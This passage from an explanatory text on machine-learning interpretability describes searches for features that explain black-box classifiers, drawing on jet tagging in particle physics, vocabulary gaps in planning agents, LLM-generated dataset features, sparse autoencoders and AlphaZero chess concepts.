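where $z_a$ is cell $a$'s share of the jet's momentum and $\theta_{ab}$ is the angular distance between cells $a$ and $b$. A larger $\kappa$ gives more weight to energetic cells, and a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to wide angles. With $\kappa=1$ and $\beta=2$, physicists can approximately derive the jet's mass from this sum and its momentum. Other members of the family involve more cells and different patterns of distances between them. The researchers combined 509 patterns with 15 settings of $\kappa$ and $\beta$, which left 7,545 candidates after they removed duplicates.

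The search then repeats four steps:

1. Find the pairs of jets that the grid network and the current feature list put in different orders. These are the disputed pairs.
2. For each candidate, compute its ADO with the grid network on the disputed pairs alone.
3. Add the candidate with the highest ADO to the list.
4. Train a new small network on the longer list and return to step 1, until its ADO with the grid network is close enough to 1.

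The essay scorer from the previous section, $f=L+2C$, shows why the disputed pairs are informative. With only length on the list, a pair is disputed if the program scores the shorter essay higher. This happens only when the shorter essay has more citations, so the number of citations matches the program on every disputed pair. The program doesn't use hedging, but hedging correlates with citations and matches the program on 83% of these pairs. The search would therefore choose citations if they were in the library. Otherwise, it might choose hedging, and the 83% match would wrongly suggest that the search had succeeded.

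For the jets, the researchers started from the six standard quantities and searched for a seventh, using a random sample of 50 million pairs. The table shows four of the candidates:

| Candidate | ADO on disputed pairs | AUC alone | AUC with the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked 1st: four cells, $\kappa=2$, $\beta=\tfrac12$ | 0.621 | 0.803 | 0.9528 |
| Ranked 3rd: number of constituents in the jet | 0.621 | 0.674 | 0.9525 |
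| Ranked 5,531st: best candidate with $\kappa=1$ | 0.529 | 0.745 | 0.9507 |
| Ranked 7,438th: the two-cell sum related to mass | 0.501 | 0.884 | 0.9506 |

The feature in the last row has the highest AUC on its own but adds almost nothing, because the mass is already on the list. A search for the best single classifier would have ranked it above the other three.

The winning quantity is

$$\sum_{a,b,c,d}(z_a z_b z_c z_d)^2\,(\theta_{ad}\,\theta_{ac}\,\theta_{ab}\,\theta_{bc})^{1/2}.$$

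This quantity is zero unless the jet has energy in at least three directions. A W boson that decays into quarks normally produces two clusters of energy, so the quantity measures departures from that pattern, and it weights the most energetic cells more heavily. Faucett and colleagues write that physicists had overlooked this class of quantities for recognising W bosons.

A search restricted to $\kappa=1$, the family physicists prefer, would have missed this feature. The best candidate with $\kappa=1$ closed only about a tenth of the gap between the six quantities and the network. Physicists prefer $\kappa=1$ because the sums then stay the same if a particle splits into two that travel in the same direction, which makes them easier to calculate from theory. If a particle with a momentum share of 0.4 splits into two with 0.2 each, the shares still add up to 0.4, but the sum of their squares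 falls from 0.16 to 0.08.

### Equal accuracy with different decisions

With seven quantities, the AUC was 0.9528, indistinguishable from the network's 0.9531 given the uncertainties. But the ADO was 0.971 with either six or seven quantities, so the two classifiers still ordered about 3% of pairs differently after the search.

These numbers are consistent because the difference in AUC depends only on which model ranks the disputed pairs correctly. The network ranked roughly 55% of them correctly when the smaller classifier used six quantities, and about 51% when it used seven. The seventh quantity therefore helped the smaller classifier make fewer errors without making its decisions noticeably more like the network's.

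Faucett and colleagues conclude that the list still lacks some of the information that the network uses. Another of their results suggests that missing information isn't the whole explanation. A network trained on 488 quantities (mass, momentum and 486 energy flow polynomials) had a slightly higher AUC than the grid network, at 0.9535, but its ADO was only 0.978, so the two networks still ordered over 2% of pairs differently. Some of this disagreement may be chance variation between trained networks. One could measure that variation by training the grid network twice from different random starting values and computing the ADO between the two copies.

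The statistical uncertainties are large enough that the exact order of the top candidates means little, and counting the jet's constituents works nearly as well as the four-cell sum. The researchers tentatively suggest that the sum describes W boson jets more finely, while the count helps with ordinary jets.

The network probably doesn't compute the winning sum either. Grid networks of this type are formally insensitive to particle splitting, unlike any sum with $\kappa=2$. The researchers note that matching the network with $\kappa=1$ sums might require groups of as many cells as the grid contains. The new quantity is a compact substitute that leads to equally accurate decisions.

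### Building a list from two quantities

Most fields don't have six well-studied quantities to start from. Faucett and colleagues therefore ran the search again with only the jet's mass and momentum:

| Quantities added | AUC | ADO with the grid network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9119 | 0.926 |
| 1 | 0.9382 | 0.957 |
| 3 | 0.9476 | 0.969 |
| 5 | 0.9504 | 0.971 |
| 7 | 0.9528 | 0.974 |

After five additions the list was as accurate as the six standard quantities, and after seven it matched the network. The final list shares only the mass with the list of seven from the first search. Two physicists could therefore explain the same network equally well while attributing its predictions to almost entirely different quantities.

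They also tested whether the search needs the black box by collecting the pairs that the list puts in the wrong order according to the true labels, instead of the pairs on which the list and the network differ. This version did better in the first round but never got above an AUC of 0.951. Some ordinary jets look more like W boson jets than some real ones do, so even the best possible classifier gets some pairs wrong. As the list improves, these pairs make up more of its errors, so the search increasingly targets errors that no classifier could avoid, whereas comparing the list with the network helps identify the avoidable ones.

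A third version trained a new classifier for every candidate feature in every round and kept the feature whose classifier made decisions most similar to the network's. It needed to add only six features. But training was so slow that the researchers had to cut the library to 486 candidates, and the guided search finished before this version completed its first round.

### What the search can miss

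The search is *greedy*, meaning that it adds the best single quantity at each step. It can therefore miss two quantities that are informative only as a pair, like the concepts in the odd-or-even example. Faucett and colleagues accept this limitation because they want each quantity to mean something on its own.

The search also can't be relied on to find combinations outside the library. Four of the six standard quantities are ratios of energy flow polynomials, and physicists designed them to recognise W bosons. The library contains the sums in these ratios but not the ratios themselves. When the search started from mass and momentum, it didn't select the three-cell sums used in these ratios and instead arrived at a different strategy.

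The make-up of the library also affects the result. It contains four times as many sums with other values of $\kappa$ as with $\kappa=1$. Faucett and colleagues themselves suggest that the second search may have added no $\kappa=1$ sum until the fourth round partly because it had fewer of them to choose from.

If no short list matches the network, either the library lacks the right quantities or the network combines them in a complicated way, and the search doesn't show which. Choosing the library requires knowledge of the field. The researchers don't know how to automate this choice and doubt that doing so would be desirable, since the choice determines what the explanation can mean. Particle physicists already had a mathematical family that covers most of what one might want to compute from a jet, but no such family exists for essays.

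### When a user's vocabulary is too small

In some applications, the feature library consists of terms the user knows. A program that explains its decisions in those terms needs to detect when they are insufficient, or it may give an incorrect explanation because those terms allow no better one.

Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, built such a system for agents that carry out a sequence of actions. The user asks why the agent didn't follow a different plan, and the system answers that the plan would have failed or cost more. One of their test cases is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids skulls and collects keys. The user supplies yes/no concepts, such as "on a ladder", with examples from which the system trains a classifier for each. If the user's plan fails because the character walks left into a skull, the system looks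 for the condition that was missing:

1. List every concept that is absent in the situation where the action failed. Here these might be "on a ladder", "holding the key" and "no skull on the left".
2. Take short random walks through the game to reach similar situations, and try the action in each.
3. Whenever the action succeeds, delete every concept on the list that is absent in that situation. If the character can walk left without the key, holding the key isn't a requirement.
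4. After a fixed number of trials, report a concept that is still on the list. If none is left, return a signal that the vocabulary is incomplete.

If "no skull on the left" had not been in the vocabulary, successful moves would eventually have removed the other two concepts and triggered the signal. For plans that work but have a high cost, the system looks for statements such as "attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500". It tries larger and larger combinations of concepts until the minimum costs add up to more than the agent's own plan costs. If the full vocabulary isn't enough, it returns the same signal.

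The procedure works for black boxes because it needs only a simulator in which the system can try actions. However, the signal can be wrong in both directions. Classifiers that recognised the concepts with an average accuracy of 99.7% still made enough mistakes that the procedure deleted the correct concept in some runs, leaving an empty list even though the vocabulary was sufficient. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore assigned each concept a probability and dropped it only when that probability fell below 1%.

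The opposite error, in which a feature is missing but nothing signals it, is harder to prevent. In their version of *Sokoban*, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the player has to turn on a switch before pushing, and the switch's cell changes from green to pink. Suppose the vocabulary contains "the cell is pink" but not "the switch is on". Every successful push happens with a pink cell, so no number of trials would rule out this concept or reveal that another is missing. The explanation would be right in this game but wrong in a version with different colours. The colour hides the gap in the vocabulary because it is a proxy for the missing concept, like hedging in the essay example.

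The system found the right explanation in every test, using vocabularies of 20 to 64 concepts, including negations. The researchers had collected the Sokoban concepts from students who played the game. All the vocabularies contained the concept needed for the explanation, so the tests don't show how reliably the system detects a missing one.

Another of their experiments supports naming a missing feature instead of only highlighting where it is. Students played the Sokoban game without knowing about the switch. When a push failed, 23 of them read which condition was missing, and 25 saw a map highlighting the parts of the screen important to a trained agent, which always included the switch. The students who read the missing condition finished in 44 seconds on average, while those who saw the map took 134.

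Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, expect a user's initial list of concepts to be incomplete in most cases. Asking for more concepts may produce many irrelevant ones, so they suggest that the system first highlight the parts of the situation that seem to matter and ask the user to describe those. The system can then test the new concepts the same way it tested the old ones. If an agent is better at the task than any person, the user may have no suitable concept to offer, and the system would have to teach one.

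### Features that a language model proposes

For text, a language model can write the candidate features. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025), a review, distinguishes interpretations that verify an idea researchers already have from those that discover a new one, and notes that verification is usually easier. A language model can turn discovery into verification by supplying thousands of ideas to check.

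Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Featurization*, do this for a collection of texts. Each feature is a statement, such as "the text implies a misunderstanding", that a language model judges to be true or false of a given text. Their procedure has four stages:

1. GPT-4o compares each text with five others chosen at random and proposes five features that set it apart. For 500 texts, this gives 2,500 candidates.
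2. A clustering program groups candidates with similar meanings into as many clusters as there are texts, and keeps one candidate from each.
3. GPT-4o judges which of the remaining features are true of which texts. Features that apply to fewer than 5% of the texts are dropped.
4. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, selects the final list. At each step, the program adds the feature that most helps this model to predict the texts word by word.

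The last stage measures *perplexity*, which falls as the model gives more probability to the words that actually come next. If the model gives every correct word a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. If reading a list of the text's features raises that probability to 1/10, the perplexity falls to 10. A good list therefore gives the model a lot of information about what the text contains.

The researchers tested whether the procedure could rediscover known categories, such as books, fashion and beauty products in Amazon reviews. They drew three sets of 500 texts from each of three sources and hid the category labels. For comparison, they showed GPT-4o 100 of the texts and asked it directly for 50 features. The full procedure produced features that correlated more strongly with the hidden categories and predicted them more accurately. It also came within 5% of its best performance with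 half as many features. The features proposed in the first stage were no better than those GPT-4o gave when asked directly, so the improvement depended on the selection that followed.

This is a mild test because product categories are easy to name. The method also favours features that describe how the texts differ, whether or not a black box responds to those differences. In a collection of essays, it would probably select the topic first, even if the grader ignored it. An investigator looking for a grader's missing features would do better to select the generated candidates that best match the grader on disputed pairs, as in the jet study. The 5% threshold could also remove a rare feature that greatly changes a few scores, though Bravansky and colleagues note that users can adjust the threshold.

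### Sparse autoencoders

A language model can propose only what it thinks to mention when it reads a few texts. A *sparse autoencoder* instead looks for recurring patterns in the internal values that a language model produces for many texts. It is a small network trained to turn a list of $D$ internal values, $\mathbf x$, into a longer list $\mathbf z$ and back again:

$$\mathbf z=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf x-\mathbf b_{\text{pre}})+\mathbf b_{\text{enc}})\bigr),\qquad \hat{\mathbf x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf z+\mathbf b_{\text{dec}}.$$

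Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the vectors $\mathbf b$ to make the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf x}$ as close as possible to $\mathbf x$. TopK sets all but the $K$ largest entries of the list to zero, and ReLU does the same to any negative ones. For example, $\mathbf x$ might have 4,000 values and $\mathbf z$ 30,000, with at most 30 entries of $\mathbf z$ nonzero for any one text. The idea is that a collection of texts covers many subjects but each text covers few. Because each text can use so few entries, each entry, or learned feature, often comes to represent one recognisable subject, such as protests or the Byzantine Empire.

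The features have no descriptions at first. To describe one, a language model compares texts where the feature's value is high with texts where it is low, and proposes a description. To check the description, a language model marks which texts fit it, and a program measures how well the marks agree with the feature's values.

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that sparse autoencoders are most useful for discovering concepts that nobody has specified in advance. It acknowledges that they have done badly when researchers already know the concept. In one evaluation of 113 tasks, such as recognising whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers did no better with the learned features than with the model's original internal values. In another, with 500 concepts, four simpler methods, including just asking a language model, detected the concepts better than sparse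 autoencoders did. Part of the reason is that an autoencoder's reconstruction of the internal values can't contain more information than the values themselves.

To discover new features, researchers in a study of news headlines that Peng and colleagues describe in their position paper trained a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of the texts. They then selected the features that best predicted how many readers engaged with a headline, and labelled them. The resulting hypotheses were more often statistically significant than those from several other methods, and raters found them more helpful. A similar study of human preferences between chatbot answers found that people often preferred toxic answers. Some of the same researchers worked on these studies and the position paper, so the results aren't independent support for its argument.

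The same approach can explain a black box if the investigator predicts the black box's output instead of readers' engagement. The numerical representations can come from a different, publicly available model, so the investigator doesn't need to look inside the black box. To find features missing from a list, the investigator could predict the residual instead of the output, which would keep features already on the list from turning up again.

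### Checking the labels

Unlike a hand-defined feature, which is computed from its definition, a learned feature has values but no definition, so someone has to guess one. The guess may be too narrow. For example, Peng and colleagues list a feature from speeches in the US Congress with the label "criticizes inaction or lack of progress by Congress", but the feature is also high for the old saying that evil triumphs when good men do nothing, which doesn't mention Congress.

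Suppose a learned feature is high in 100 of 1,000 essays, and its label is "cites a source". People find that 150 essays cite a source, but only 80 of them are among the 100. An attribution computed from the feature's values would describe those 100 essays, including 20 that cite no source, and leave out 70 essays that cite one. Peng and colleagues recommend setting the learned values aside once the feature has a label. The investigator then marks every text according to the label and tests whether these marks predict the outcome. If they do, the investigator can add the label to the list as an ordinary defined feature and recalculate all the attributions.

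This check protects against bad labels and accidental correlations, but it can't find concepts that the autoencoder missed, and a well-labelled feature can still be a proxy. A library of 30,000 learned features covers far more than a person could think of, but that is too many labels to check by hand, so another language model usually does most of the checking.

### Whether learned features are reproducible

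If an autoencoder found the concepts a model uses, training it twice should give the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested this by changing only the random starting values. When they trained an autoencoder with 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features appeared in both versions. They found the same problem in other layers, models and data sets. Autoencoders that use TopK were less consistent than an older type that penalises large values in $\mathbf z$.

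Xiangchen Song and colleagues were more optimistic in another 2025 paper. They measured consistency by pairing the features of two autoencoders and averaging the similarity within the pairs. With suitable design choices, TopK autoencoders reached 0.80 on a scale where 1 means identical features. The two papers' results are hard to compare directly, because one is an average similarity and the other is a share of matching features, and the autoencoders differed. Both papers treat consistency as something to measure, which requires more than one training run.

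A feature that an autoencoder finds may disappear when the autoencoder is trained again. This is a problem for anyone who claims that the model "contains" that feature. It matters less to someone who only wants candidates for a feature list, since they can train several autoencoders and pool the features, and each candidate still has to pass a test on the black box's outputs. But a search that finds nothing new in one run is weak evidence that the list is complete.

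### Chess concepts that people had to learn

McGrath and colleagues programmed concepts that chess players already knew. In a 2023 paper on concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero, Lisa Schut and colleagues searched for concepts that players might not know. They started from positions where AlphaZero's search strongly preferred one line of play to another. They then looked for a direction in the network's internal values that separated the positions in the better line from those in the worse one, and treated each such direction as a candidate concept.

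They then applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, and kept the concept if that version then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. The second tested whether the concept was new. They kept it if it could be described better using the network's internal values from AlphaZero's own games than using those from human games.

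Finally, they tried to teach the remaining concepts to four leading grandmasters. The players solved puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in such puzzles, and then solved new ones. All four did better after studying the moves. Practice with unusual positions could explain some of the improvement, and four players are too few to measure its size. Still, the result suggests that experts can learn at least some concepts outside ordinary human play.

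The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, without definitions. To add such a concept to a feature list, someone has to compute it from AlphaZero's internal values or write a rule that gives similar results for the same positions. With a black box, the internal values aren't available, so only the rule is possible. Writing a rule brings back the problem of labels, because a rule that fits the examples may still differ from what the grandmasters learned and from what AlphaZero computes.
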